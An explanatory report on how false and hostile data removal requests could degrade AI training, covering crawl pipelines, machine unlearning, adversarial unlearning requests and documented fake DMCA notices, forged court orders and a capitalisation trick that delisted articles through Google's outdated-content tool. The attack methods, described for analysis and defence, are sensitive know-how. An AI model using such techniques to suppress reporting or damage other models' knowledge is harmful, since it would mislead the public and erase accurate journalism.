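# False and Hostile Data Removal Requests as an Attack on AI Training

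## How data removal requests reach AI training data

In a data removal request, a person or organization asks whoever holds or distributes a piece of information to remove it. The request may go to the company that hosts a web page, a search engine that links to the page, or an AI developer that trained a model on it. Most requesters have ordinary motives. Copyright owners want to remove unlicensed copies of their work, and private individuals want to remove old or wrong information about themselves. In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a right to demand that companies delete their personal data, with exceptions for some research and for the public interest.

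Removal requests can affect AI because large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text that developers collect from the public web. A model cannot learn from a page that was removed before anyone collected it. Someone who wanted to keep a company's safety record out of future models might therefore try to get the reporting removed instead of publishing falsehoods. A *removal channel* is any procedure through which an outsider can get an organisation to take data down, delist it, exclude it from a crawl, delete it from a dataset or make a model unlearn it.

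### From web page to model

A web page is stored on a host, which may be the publisher's own server or a platform such as YouTube. Programs called crawlers automatically copy pages from hosts. Many developers start from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation whose collections go back to 2008. They extract the text from these copies, discard spam and duplicates, and decide how much of each kind of material to keep. The result is a *training corpus*, the text or images from which a model learns. In a training run, software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the text in the corpus well. The deployed product contains the parameters but not the corpus, and deleting something from the corpus after training does not change the parameters.

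*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on an open language model, gives figures for one such pipeline. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl collections, the last from December 2024. Filtering for spam, length, repetition and language left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The final mixture for the main training stage used 3.15 billion web documents, which supplied about three quarters of its 5.93 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). About one in eighty of the collected documents reached the model, although many of the discarded ones were copies of text that stayed in.

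### Where an outsider can ask for removal

An outsider can ask for removal at five points along this route: the host, the search index, the crawler, the dataset and the trained model.

Removing a page at its host is the most effective way to keep it out of future crawls. Once the host deletes the page or puts it behind a password, crawlers can no longer fetch it from that address, as Google explains in its advice to site owners. Copies on other sites remain, as do copies that crawlers made earlier. Outsiders often send hosts a *takedown notice*, a legal demand to remove material, most often under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Claims of ownership can be hard to settle. In *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*, Gault (2026) described a company founded in 2025 that claimed the copyright in an artist's five-year-old recording.

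*Delisting* a page removes it from a search engine's index, the database from which the engine draws its results, but leaves the page online. Delisting alone therefore need not change what any AI model learns. *Fake DMCA Complaints Keep Erasing Real Pages From Google* (Southern, 2026) reports that copyright complaints can delist live pages before anyone has resolved the dispute. Google's *Removals and SafeSearch reports tool*, a help page for owners who want to hide their own pages for about six months, states that Google can keep crawling a blocked address and that the block affects no other search engine. Common Crawl runs its own crawler, so a page missing from Google's results can still enter Common Crawl's archive and then a training corpus.

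Site owners use a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, which are automated visitors, which parts of a site they may fetch. The file is an *opt-out signal*, a machine-readable statement that content should stay out of crawls or AI training. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit of such files, notes that robots.txt is not legally enforceable, although all major search engines respect it. Owners set rules for each crawler by name, such as Googlebot for Google Search and CCBot for Common Crawl, so they can block Common Crawl and still appear in Google's results. Common Crawl applies these rules only when it crawls, according to *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), a study of how opt-outs affect a model's performance. Pages that CCBot copied before the block stay in the archive.

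When preparing a dataset, a developer can also apply an opt-out to data collected earlier. The team behind Apertus, an open language model from Switzerland, removed data collected since 2013 from sites that now block AI crawlers (*Apertus*, 2025). *Apertus 1.5* (2026) states the general rule that when a page's owner opts out, earlier crawls of the same address are also removed. Whoever controls a domain now could therefore withdraw what previous owners published there. The rule works only where a dataset still records the page's address. Some image collections record only the address of the server that held the picture, and the Apertus team found it technically impossible to apply site-level opt-outs to those.

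Individuals can also send a developer an *erasure request*, a legal request that an organisation delete data about them, but the developer again has trouble finding the data. The French data protection authority has proposed that people supply an exact copy of the document they want removed, so that the developer can search for it. In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Tilburg University law professor Lokke Moerel doubts that this would usually work, because a document is unlikely to survive processing in its original form. Even if the developer deletes the data, the web page, other organisations' datasets and existing models remain unchanged.

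The last point a removal request can reach is the trained model. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes how people can stop information about them from appearing in ChatGPT's responses, and adds that this does not remove the information from websites or search engines. It does not promise to remove the information from the model's parameters. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *removal*, which eliminates the influence of training data on a model's parameters, from *suppression*, which keeps certain content out of its outputs. According to Moerel, many providers answer personal data requests by blocking outputs, which is suppression. Delisting can also affect a chatbot's answers without changing the model, because ChatGPT may search the web while composing a reply and would miss a page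 that its search service no longer lists.

### What unlearning means

Changing the parameters themselves calls for *machine unlearning*: altering a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been in its training corpus. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, write the aim as

Unlearn(θ, D_f) ≈ A(D \ D_f)

θ denotes the parameters of the existing model, and D is the full dataset it was trained on. D_f is the *forget set*, the part of D that the model should unlearn. D \ D_f is the rest of D, the *retain set*, whose effect the model should keep. The training algorithm A turns a dataset into parameters, so A(D \ D_f) is the model that the developer would get by retraining from scratch without the forget set. Unlearn takes the old parameters and the forget set and returns new parameters. The sign ≈ means that, ideally, nobody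 could tell the result from the retrained model.

*Exact unlearning* produces a model statistically equivalent to one retrained without the deleted data. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different parameters. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) therefore requires that the unlearned and retrained models follow the same probability distribution rather than have identical parameters. Retraining from scratch meets this requirement by definition, but Bogen and colleagues say its cost is often prohibitive for today's largest models. SISA, another exact method, requires less retraining. It splits the data into k parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines their answers, so deleting one example requires retraining only one of the k models (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak, 2025, *How to Protect Models against Adversarial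 Unlearning?*).

*Approximate unlearning* adjusts the existing parameters to imitate the retrained model. Li and colleagues describe the usual method as minimising the sum L_forget + λ·L_retain. L_forget falls as the model loses what it learned from the forget set, L_retain stays low as long as the model performs well on everything else, and λ sets the balance between them. Such methods need much less computation but give weaker assurance that the data's influence has gone. In October 2026, Cianfarani and Cohen judged unlearning methods not yet suitable for large-scale deployment.

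Many approximate methods rely on *gradient ascent*. Ordinary training makes small changes to the model's parameters to reduce its error on training examples. Gradient ascent instead changes the parameters to raise the error on the forget set, step by step, until the model no longer reproduces that material. Because the same parameters also store other knowledge, this can damage knowledge that nobody asked to delete. The retain term in the recipe is meant to limit that damage.

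### What counts as abuse

People can abuse a removal channel in two ways. They can falsely claim authority over the data, for example by posing as the copyright owner, the person a page describes, or that person's lawyer. They can also make a valid request for a hidden harmful purpose, such as making a model less accurate or damaging its knowledge of something else. Jasiorski and colleagues use the term *adversarial unlearning* for requests sent to degrade a model. Li and colleagues showed experimentally that a legitimate request about one subject can damage a model's knowledge of another subject not named in the request.

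In an ordinary privacy or copyright request, the requester has real authority and wants the removal for its own sake. A person who wants an embarrassing but accurate article removed may have a weak case, but asking is not abuse. Review procedures suit such disputes. OpenAI asks for proof of identity and detailed reasons, then weighs factors such as the person's role in public life, the age and accuracy of the information, and the public interest. An identity check may stop an impostor, but it doesn't test motive, so an applicant with genuine papers and a harmful plan can pass. OpenAI also states that it judges accuracy from the information submitted with the request and "cannot independently investigate disputed facts", so a genuine applicant could misstate the facts and still succeed.

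Organised deletion is harder to classify. In a *data strike*, users withhold their data from a technology company to put pressure on it. Cianfarani and Cohen treat strikes and attacks within the same mathematical framework, since in both cases people choose deletions for their effect on the model. But an openly declared strike by people who delete their own data has no hidden purpose, so it falls outside the definition of abuse used here, even if it harms the model just as much.

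Removal also differs from *data poisoning*, which means adding or altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. An *omission attack* only removes examples, so a filter for suspicious text can't detect it. The practical difficulty is getting other people's material removed rather than hiding planted material. Some attacks on unlearning combine the two methods by planting data that does harm only after a later deletion.

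### Five conditions for a successful attack

For an abusive request to change what a model does, five things have to happen:

1. The organisation that receives the request accepts it.
2. The organisation really removes the data and does not merely hide it.
3. The copies of the data go too.
4. A later training run or unlearning step uses the reduced data.
5. The model's behaviour changes as a result.

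Acceptance may be the easiest condition to meet. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes a false notice that briefly worked against an article about a search-marketing firm. An accepted request can still fail the second condition if it leads only to delisting, which leaves the data on the web, or to output blocking, which leaves it in the model's parameters.

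Duplicate pages on the open web are a serious obstacle to an attacker trying to remove content from training data. In the *Olmo 3* pipeline, 67% of the documents that survived filtering were exact duplicates, and the developers kept the most recently crawled page from each cluster of near-identical ones. Getting one copy removed before this step achieves little, because deduplication will keep another. After deduplication, however, a single deletion from the finished dataset may remove the only remaining copy.

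The effect of a removal request also depends on when it arrives. The developers of Apertus 1.5 continued training from the parameters of Apertus 1.0. A site that opted out between the two versions kept its pages out of the new data, but the starting parameters already contained whatever the older model had learned from those pages. The team also froze the list of datasets before each training stage, because changing it midway would have caused the software to repeat or skip documents. A dataset withdrawn during a stage would presumably have stayed in until that stage ended.

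Even if a developer deletes the data completely and fully retrains the model, users may notice no difference. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model might still draw something resembling Spiderman after a developer removed every copyrighted image of him, because models generalise from other material. When Jasiorski and colleagues deleted up to 30% of an image classifier's training examples at random and retrained it from scratch, accuracy barely fell. Random deletion is a poor guide to an attack, though. Cianfarani and Cohen found that deletion requests chosen for maximum effect damaged image classifiers clearly more than random requests did.

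As of early December 2026, there is no known public report of an incident that meets all five conditions. In the closest reported cases, including those that Techdirt and Southern describe, pages disappeared from view, but there is no evidence that a model changed. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such attack has occurred. As *Apertus 1.5* notes, the most capable models are available only through proprietary interfaces, and even the strongest openly released ones typically come without their training data. An outsider who suspected that a false request had altered such a model would usually have no training data to check.

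## False copyright notices against news articles

The best-documented abuse of removal channels involves false copyright notices sent to Google against news articles. The procedure comes from section 512 of the US copyright statute, which Congress added through the DMCA in 1998. Under the section's *safe harbour*, a copyright owner can't collect damages from an online service for what its users post or what it links to, if the service removes the material promptly after a valid notice and meets some other conditions. Section 512(c) covers hosts, and 512(d) search engines. Because Google is an American company, the procedure also affects what people in Estonia or Finland find when they search for a story in their own press.

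### From notice to restoration

Google's *Complaint* (2023), filed in a lawsuit against two alleged senders of bulk false notices, lists what a valid notice must contain. The sender must sign it, identify the copyrighted work and the pages to remove, and give contact details. The sender must also state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, affirm that the information is accurate and swear, under penalty of perjury, to be acting for the copyright owner. On Google's web form, the sender signs by typing a name and makes the statements by ticking boxes. The sender must link to the supposed original but does not have to prove ownership.

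The penalty of perjury in a copyright notice applies only to the sender's claim of authority to act for the copyright owner. An impostor who poses as a newspaper therefore risks prosecution, but a sender who owns a work and wrongly accuses a page of copying it has not made that accusation under penalty of perjury.

Google uses both software and human reviewers to check notices. After confirming that a notice contains the required elements, it delists the pages "if appropriate", according to its complaint. Search Engine Journal's *Google's DMCA Removal System Is Being Exploited To Erase Real Pages* reports that Google acknowledges it can't always verify a request or warn the site owner before removing a page. Searchers see only a line at the foot of the results, with a link to the notice in Lumen, a public archive of removal requests.

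An owner who wants the page restored must send a counter-notice. Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022) points out that the law requires more of the owner at this stage than it required of the accuser. The owner must provide contact details, possibly to someone hostile, and swear under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. According to Waugh (2026), in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world*, the claimant then has 10 to 14 business days to file a federal lawsuit, after which the page returns if they have not sued. An owner who objects immediately and meets no opposition can therefore still lose two to three weeks of search traffic, unless Google acts sooner. Neither side has to prove who wrote the article until someone goes to court.

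Under Section 512(f), anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice is liable for the resulting damages, including legal costs. To collect, the victim has to find the sender, show that the sender knew the claim was false, and show a loss. The law firm Finnegan describes a case in which a group called Straight Pride sent a notice against a blog post that quoted the group's own statement. The blog's host, Automattic, took the post down, then sued together with the blogger and won damages.

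Such outcomes are unusual. The British think tank Tax Policy Associates, in its investigation *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024), expects damages in a typical case to be very small, although legal fees might be large. Techdirt complains in *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024) that the section "has no real teeth". Courtney Radsch, a media-policy researcher whom Waugh interviewed, knew of no case in which prosecutors had used the perjury provision against someone who targeted journalists.

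### Why a search engine removes first

A search engine takes a much greater legal risk by keeping a pirated page than by removing an innocent one. If Google keeps a pirated page in its results after a valid notice, it risks losing the safe harbour and paying damages. If it removes an innocent page, the publisher suffers, but Google faces almost no legal cost, as Techdirt observes. An early FAQ from the project that became Lumen, *Does a DMCA takedown mean the material taken down was infringing?*, adds that a provider avoids the risk of damages by following the procedure, whether or not it would otherwise have been liable. Removal therefore does not imply a finding that anyone copied anything.

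Sources disagree about how much choice this leaves Google. Montti (2026), in *Google's DMCA Crisis Is Disrupting The Web. It Will Only Get Worse*, argues that the statute leaves little room to refuse. Tax Policy Associates thinks Google could simply ask senders for identification. Google required its author to supply a passport image and a selfie to take control of the information panel beside search results for his name, yet people can file takedown notices in the names of companies that do not exist.

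The statute requires a notice to include contact details but not proof of identity. If Google rejected a notice because the sender hadn't supplied a passport, the copyright owner could presumably argue that Google had ignored a valid notice. Google can still reject notices whose contents look wrong, such as one that names an article on a different subject as the original, and Techdirt credits it with rejecting questionable notices more aggressively than most sites do. Radsch points out that Google publishes the requests it receives, while other platforms, such as Meta, do not. Services that reject fewer notices and publish fewer of them may well make more mistakes that nobody notices.

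### Backdated copies

Some senders copy a genuine article to another site, backdate the copy, and tell Google that the original is plagiarised. A reviewer who opens both links finds the same text, with the earlier date on the copy. After filing the notice, the sender deletes the copy, so the text can disappear from search results without remaining on any site the sender controls.

Much of the evidence about this practice comes from Lumen, an archive of removal requests. Wendy Seltzer founded it in 2002 as Chilling Effects, when she was a fellow at what is now Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Lumen has only the information in the notice itself, so it can't identify an anonymous sender. An entry also doesn't prove that the platform acted on the request. Researchers have still used the archive to find patterns across many notices. Harvard Law School's *Shine On* recounts an early example from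 2016, when the law professor Eugene Volokh used it to identify suspect court orders.

In 2022 Shreya Tewari, a research fellow at Lumen, reported on notices that relied on backdated copies. She found nearly 34,000 that appeared to misuse the procedure, according to Techdirt's 2022 article. Thirty senders submitted them, targeting 550 domains, mostly online news sites. The articles generally concerned corruption, sexual harassment or other alleged misconduct by the same set of people. Tewari counted requests, whether or not they led to removals, and probably missed some because Lumen can only search notices that recipients share with it.

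Some companies sell this service as "reputation management". Tax Policy Associates cites investigations by the journalism organisations Forbidden Stories and Rest of World into Eliminalia, a Spanish firm that used backdated copies on a large scale. Individuals offer takedowns too. Waugh found dozens of profiles advertising them on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, some for as little as €20 per request.

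Tax Policy Associates encountered the technique as a target, after it published an article in November 2023 criticising a public relations firm. According to a notice it later reproduced, a sender calling itself LMG Media Group, with an address in the United Arab Emirates, told Google on 22 January 2024 that the article had copied a page on another site. In a second notice, "Lamar Media Corporation" cited a different copy, whose web address contained a date 19 days earlier than the one in the real article's address. Both senders described the article as "completely infringing", a phrase a lawyer would be unlikely to use.

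The author searched Lumen for that phrase and found 180 notices with identical text from senders with "Media Corporation" in their names. The companies appeared to be fictitious. Six of them claimed to own the same *Law Gazette* report about a solicitor whom a tribunal had struck off for misleading a court. Other notices targeted US court records and reports of alleged sexual misconduct. A counter-notice restored the think tank's own article. The author could not establish who was running the campaign, whether Eliminalia or another business with a similar model.

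Other newsrooms have reported similar notices. According to Waugh, senders repeatedly used backdated copies in 2023 to target reporting on Russia by the British site Byline Times. *Whitewashing the web* (Mallia, 2025) describes false notices against Maltese articles about a major corruption scandal. Lumen also discovered a coordinated and possibly automated campaign against articles about a Russian Olympian, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

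A false notice need not be part of a campaign. *Tell Them To Bring Out The Whole Ocean*, a copy of a Lumen post, reports that Google delisted an article by climate scientists on Atlantic currents and a page by the Sierra Club, an environmental charity, on plastic paint after receiving notices sent on behalf of an adult performer on OnlyFans. Neither page had copied anyone's work. The author saw no sign that a fossil-fuel company or political activist was behind the notices. Counting wrongly delisted pages therefore overstates the number of deliberate attacks.

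### Cases from 2025 and 2026

On 6 March 2025 the journalism cooperative Investigate Europe and partner newsrooms in several countries published an investigation into the gambling company Soft2bet. *Soft2bet* (Peigné, 2025) described a network of betting sites operating without the necessary licences. Over the next three months Google received more than 50 false notices against the coverage. In 39 of them the sender posed as Investigate Europe and accused its partners, or others who quoted the findings, of copying its article. Other senders used backdated copies on the blogging platform Tumblr, which they deleted once Google had delisted the real articles.

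*Frivolous Google copyright claims ‘censor’ Investigate Europe gambling exposé* (Peigné, 2025) reported on 5 June that Google had delisted articles by Amphora Media in Malta, Frontstory in Poland, Reporters United in Greece and Delfi in Estonia after copyright complaints, but had never delisted Investigate Europe's own version. The affected outlets got their articles restored by filing counter-notices, but new complaints soon followed. Investigate Europe did not identify the senders. Soft2bet did not answer its questions about the notices, and had denied wrongdoing in response to the original investigation.

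On 25 March 2026, Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, published an investigation into Clickout Media, a company that had bought news websites and used their standing in Google's rankings to promote online casinos. By 30 March the investigation was missing from Google's results. Ponsford (2026), in *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results*, traced the removal to a copyright notice from an unnamed private entity, filed through a "US Hub". The sender claimed to own the copied work but identified the original as a 2024 article from the technology site The Verge, which had not complained. Google also delisted a follow-up by another trade publication, Search Engine Land. Press Gazette's article was back on 31 March, and PPC Land's *Google reinstates articles exposing Clickout Media after bogus DMCA takedowns* reports that both articles returned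 within days.

The second removal, which came to light on 30 June, was of an article about error-filled stories by AI-generated reporters on sports sites that Clickout Media had bought. *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that an entity called DRF Corp claimed Press Gazette had copied a since-deleted Reddit post about online casinos. The article was back in Google search by 2 July. According to Waugh, DRF, or someone using its name, had filed more than 10,000 requests. Neither Press Gazette nor Techdirt established who was behind the notices.

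Around the same time, Gergely Orosz, who writes the technology newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, publicised another notice. The search consultant Glenn Gabe noted in a post on 1 July that the sender apparently lived on an uninhabited island near Antarctica, according to the trade site Search Engine Roundtable. Google warns in its FAQ on copyright removals that a sender may report one country while living in another.

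The longest outage affected the Helsinki Times, an English-language newspaper in Finland. In an editorial of 26 October 2026, the Helsinki Times (2026) complained that false notices had kept its consumer guides, its specialised reporting and pages on affiliated sites out of Google's results for months. Its counter-notices were still in a queue.

| Target | Reported | Stated or apparent claimant | Supposed original | Restoration |
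|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate Europe's partners | 5 June 2025 | Impostors posing as Investigate Europe; unnamed others | Investigate Europe's article; backdated Tumblr copies | After counter-notices, followed by new complaints |
| Press Gazette, first article | 30 March 2026 | Unnamed entity, via a "US Hub" | Unrelated article in The Verge | 31 March 2026 |
| Press Gazette, second article | 30 June 2026 | DRF Corp | Deleted Reddit post about casinos | By 2 July 2026 |
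| Case publicised by Gergely Orosz | 1 July 2026 | Sender with an address on an uninhabited island | – | – |
| Helsinki Times and affiliated sites | 26 October 2026 | – | – | Still missing after months |

Publicity may explain part of the difference in restoration times. Press Gazette asked Google for comment on the first removal and had its article back within about a day, but few website owners can seek comment as a news outlet. Owners must also notice a removal before they can respond to it, and Press Gazette learned of both removals from search-marketing professionals, not from Google. Senders can also prolong an outage by filing again. Pedro Dias, who used to work on search quality at Google, estimates that one notice causes an outage of at least two weeks and that repeated notices against the same address can extend it to a couple of months.

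Even a few days' absence can serve the sender's purpose. Techdirt notes that the first Press Gazette article was missing during what was probably the period of greatest public interest. Influencing a training corpus this way would be harder, because the article would have to be unavailable every time a crawler visited.

### Google's notice volumes and its 2023 lawsuit

Google's copyright team receives too many requests to read each one carefully. *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*, by Van der Sar for the news site TorrentFreak, analysed the company's raw data in early December 2026. Copyright owners and their agents had reported 21.3 billion URLs (web addresses), including 3.4 billion since early May. Those 3.4 billion came in 11.9 million requests, or about 57,000 requests and 16 million URLs a day. From May to September, senders reported roughly 550 million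 URLs a month. In 2023, Google had given its *annual* load as more than 600 million.

Of the 3.4 billion recent URLs, Google removed 2.18 billion from its results. Another 1.14 billion were not in its index. It had taken no action on the rest or was still reviewing them. Google therefore removed about 96% of the reported pages that were in its index. It also accepts notices for pages it has not yet indexed and blocks them from ever appearing in its results.

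These totals don't measure fraud. Most notices concern piracy, and the largest senders include Link-Busters, which works for major book publishers, and Aylo, the parent company of Pornhub. The addresses they report most often belong to pornography sites and pirate libraries such as Anna's Archive. If most notices were accurate, the removal rate would be high. Fraud on the scale of the press cases would barely affect these totals, since even the 10,000 requests attributed to DRF would make up less than 0.1% of the 11.9 million.

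Google sometimes pursues people who send false notices. In November 2023 it sued Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, two men it believed to be in Vietnam, for trying to remove competing T-shirt sellers from its results. Google alleged they used at least 65 accounts to send false notices against more than 117,000 URLs, and it suspected fraud in notices against another half a million. According to the complaint, the senders variously claimed to represent Amazon, Elon Musk and Taylor Swift, and in some notices they entered "TESTTT" or "this is funny game" as the company name.

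Google's systems nevertheless removed many of the pages before the company or the site owners worked out what was happening. In the worst case, according to Google, notices against more than 35,000 of one retailer's URLs cost the retailer and its sellers over $5 million in revenue during the 2022 holiday season, and cost Google itself $2–3 million.

The defendants never appeared in court, so no trial tested Google's figures. On 27 September 2024 Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted a default judgment in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024). He permanently barred the two men from sending notices based on false claims of ownership and from opening Google accounts. Google's complaint had sought damages, but its request for a default judgment asked for no money. TorrentFreak, in *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA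 Takedowns*, thought the injunction unlikely to have much effect on other scammers. The 2025 and 2026 cases support that view, although they can't show how many people the lawsuit deterred.

### The case for fast takedown

In defense of its process, Google told Tax Policy Associates in 2024 that it combines automated and human review to detect abuse, including backdating, and that it tracks networks of abusers and gives their requests extra scrutiny. In an earlier statement that Waugh quotes, Google said that the vast majority of its removals come from senders with a proven record of valid notices. That is plausible, given who sends most notices, but it offers publishers little reassurance, because Google could handle almost every notice about pirated films correctly and still often mishandle the small number against investigative reporting. Outsiders can't calculate the error rate for that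 group because nobody has a full count of the false notices that Google rejected.

The procedure is already too slow for copyright owners and leaves them too much of the work. The Copyright Alliance (2020), which represents them, argued at a briefing on the law that section 512 had lost much of its potential effectiveness. It was concerned, among other things, about the rule on how precisely a notice must identify works when many appear on a single site. Dominic Young, who runs the payments company Axate, told Waugh that owners must "police the entire internet" for stolen copies and can get little beyond removal when they find one. *Google's DMCA Takedown System Fails Author in 2026, Leaving Pirated Books Accessible* (ingve, 2026) summarizes one author's complaint that Google, which had long removed pirated copies of the author's books promptly, became unresponsive after introducing a new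 automated system.

These complaints limit the available remedies, because any check that slows down false notices against newspapers also slows down honest notices against pirate libraries, unless Google can tell the two apart in advance. Radsch proposes limiting bulk filing and requiring people who file against journalistic outlets to show evidence of their copyright. A rule that applied only to news sites would leave most anti-piracy work unaffected, but someone would have to decide which sites count as journalism, and pages like the climate scientists' article might not qualify.

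### From search results to training data

The press cases clearly meet the first of the five conditions for a successful attack on training, which is that the recipient accepts the request. Google accepted notices from impostors, from companies that do not appear to exist and from a sender who cited an article on a different subject. The cases don't show what share of such notices succeeds, because journalists mostly hear about the ones that worked.

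The evidence suggests that the second condition, real removal of the data, was not met, because delisting left the articles on the publishers' own sites. Copies also survived, and Investigate Europe's version of the gambling investigation stayed in Google's index throughout. In a backdating fraud, the sender creates another copy of the article, and a crawler that visited before the sender deleted it would have collected the text from there too.

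Notices to hosts come closer to removing data. *‘I terminated this channel’*, from the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), describes how YouTube closed the news outlet Monitori's channel after false copyright complaints. The man who admitted to having the channel closed offered to withdraw his complaints for $380 per video and did not reveal who had hired him. Days later, Facebook took down Monitori's page after another false claim. Both platforms eventually restored the material, and OCCRP does not report that any training corpus lost it in the meantime.

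Delisting an article from Google could also affect AI products that draw on Google's results. In autumn 2025, Reddit sued several companies, including the AI search company Perplexity, over the use of Reddit posts taken from those results. According to Techdirt, Reddit alleges that a firm called SerpAPI copied Google's results pages and gave Perplexity and others access to the content. If so, an AI search service that got its content this way would not receive a delisted article until Google restored it.

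There is no comparable public evidence that any developer selects training pages from Google's index. Google both runs the index and trains its own models, but whether a copyright removal from Search also keeps a page out of its training data is an open question. An outside developer could also import false notices unintentionally. Google offers its full record of reported URLs as a bulk download, and a developer might use it as a blocklist to keep pirate sites out of a corpus. Unless the developer first removed the entries for successful counter-notices and rejected requests, the blocklist would also exclude news articles that Google had long since restored.

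## Forged court orders, privacy requests and a misused Google tool

Besides copyright claims, Google considers other grounds for delisting a page: court rulings that the page is defamatory, requests under European privacy law and reports that the page no longer exists. AI developers also take privacy requests.

### Forged and fraudulent court orders

Google's *What is a content removal request?* explains that the company generally relies on courts to decide whether a page is defamatory, so an accusation alone is not enough to get a page delisted. A complainant can therefore sue the author and send Google the resulting order. The order does not bind Google, which was not a party to the case. But according to Google's *Circumvention, counterfeit, and court orders*, the company may voluntarily remove a page if the order is signed by a judge and identifies specific URLs as unlawful.

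Eugene Volokh began searching Lumen in the summer of 2016, after learning of a few falsified court orders. Harvard Law School reports that close to 200 of the 700 orders he found from a four-year period were forged, fraudulent or highly suspicious, including at least 80 outright forgeries.

Volokh's own later figures differ a little. He published the full study in 2021 and reprinted its introduction on his legal blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, as *Someone Trying to Vanish My Article About People Trying to Vanish Articles*. He counts about 700 *seemingly legitimate* orders from 2012 to mid-October 2016, plus more than 200 suspect ones. By that count, a little over a fifth were suspect, whereas Harvard's wording implies more than a quarter. The true share could be higher, because Volokh could not tell how many of the 700 involved frauds too subtle to catch.

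| Type of suspect order | Volokh's count |
|---|---|
| Apparent forgery | Over 90, some from after October 2016 |
| No real attempt to find and notify the defendant | About 60 |
| Defendant who may not exist | Over 30 |
| Defendant who apparently did not write the page | Probably over 30 |
| Aimed at government documents or newspaper articles that the defendant did not write | About 10 |

Outright forgeries were the easiest to identify, because Lumen's copies of orders usually showed a case number, which Volokh looked up in the court's records. One order, supposedly from a court in Miami, declared a business reporter's article libellous. Its case number belonged to an unrelated lawsuit, and nobody had sued the reporter, but Google had delisted the article. Volokh thinks this delisting was an exception, and that Google checks most orders against court records and ignores most forgeries.

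A genuine order obtained by fraud passes that check. In the scheme Volokh describes, a reputation-management company sues an invented person, then sends the court a document in which this person admits to the libel. The judge sees that both parties agree and signs the order. Volokh had to look for the defendants to detect such cases. In an early group of about 25 suspected cases, 15 gave the defendant's address, and a private investigator could not find any of these defendants there, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. In another case, the defendant supposedly lived in Turkey, but a Colorado notary had certified the signature, using a stamp with the implausible number 20121234567. In other schemes, a real person falsely confesses to writing the page, so even the notarised signature is authentic.

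Some court orders go to publishers instead of search engines, and these matter more for training data. People with expunged criminal records sometimes ask newspapers to edit or remove old crime reports. As far as Volokh knows, Google doesn't act on expungement orders, but some newspapers might. Editors have no good way to verify these orders because courts seal or even destroy the files. A forged order could therefore get an article removed from the newspaper's own site before the next crawler visits.

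Several people who forged orders faced prosecution. *Businessman Pleads Guilty To Conspiracy To Forge A Federal Judge’s Signature*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes how Michael Arnstein sent Google more than ten counterfeit orders between 2014 and 2017 to hide criticism of his company, and often succeeded. In an email quoted by prosecutors, Arnstein complained that he had spent $30,000 and nearly two years trying to do this legitimately, when someone with Photoshop could have done it in a day for $200. "google isn't checking this stuff", he wrote. He received nine months in prison and a $20,000 fine. The Volokh Conspiracy's *9 Months in Prison for Forging Court Orders* describes Lumen as instrumental in the prosecution.

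There had been at least two earlier convictions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two past prosecutions for forged court orders in libel takedown cases* recounts that one of the defendants, who ran some small music labels, had sent a forged order to WordPress, which hosted a critical blog. Lumen (2017) noted a lawsuit by the Texas attorney general against a California company whose business model allegedly relied on falsified orders. Prosecutors have evidently found a forged judge's signature easier to pursue than a false copyright notice against a journalist. Courtney Radsch knew of no perjury case over such a notice.

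Volokh opposes making platforms obey such orders. When he wrote the study, Congress was considering whether to remove platforms' immunity from libel claims if they ignored a court's finding of defamation. He argued that platforms are the first line of defence against fraud only while they are free to ask for more documents or refuse. Someone later sent Google a copyright notice against the study itself, claiming that the law review's version was an unauthorised copy of the one on Volokh's website. Google used similar discretion and left the page in its results.

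### Articles that vanished through a tool for outdated pages

In 2025 someone got three articles delisted without making any legal claim. Google's *Refresh Outdated Content tool* describes a form that people who do not own a page can use to report that it has gone or changed significantly, so that Google updates its results. The instructions tell users not to report pages merely because they think the information is wrong or illegal.

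The articles concerned a technology executive. The independent journalist Jack Poulson had written two of them. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American non-profit, had published the third, which covered attempts to suppress Poulson's reporting. Those attempts had included a defamation lawsuit, which a court dismissed, and fraudulent copyright notices from someone claiming to represent the executive, but neither had removed the reporting.

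The attack exploited the way Google handled capital letters in web addresses. It worked as follows:

1. The attacker took the address of a live article and changed the capitalisation of some letters in its last part.
2. No page existed at the altered address, so the publisher's server returned a "404" error, the standard code for a missing page.
3. The attacker reported the altered address as outdated, and Google's crawler confirmed the error.
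4. Google's removal system ignored the difference in capitalisation and delisted the real article along with the address that didn't exist.

Whenever Google indexed the article again, someone submitted another variant. The foundation counted nine requests against its own article and 21 against Poulson's two articles, all between 7 May and 23 June 2025. The matching dates suggested a single attacker, but Google does not record who uses the tool, and the executive did not answer the foundation's questions.

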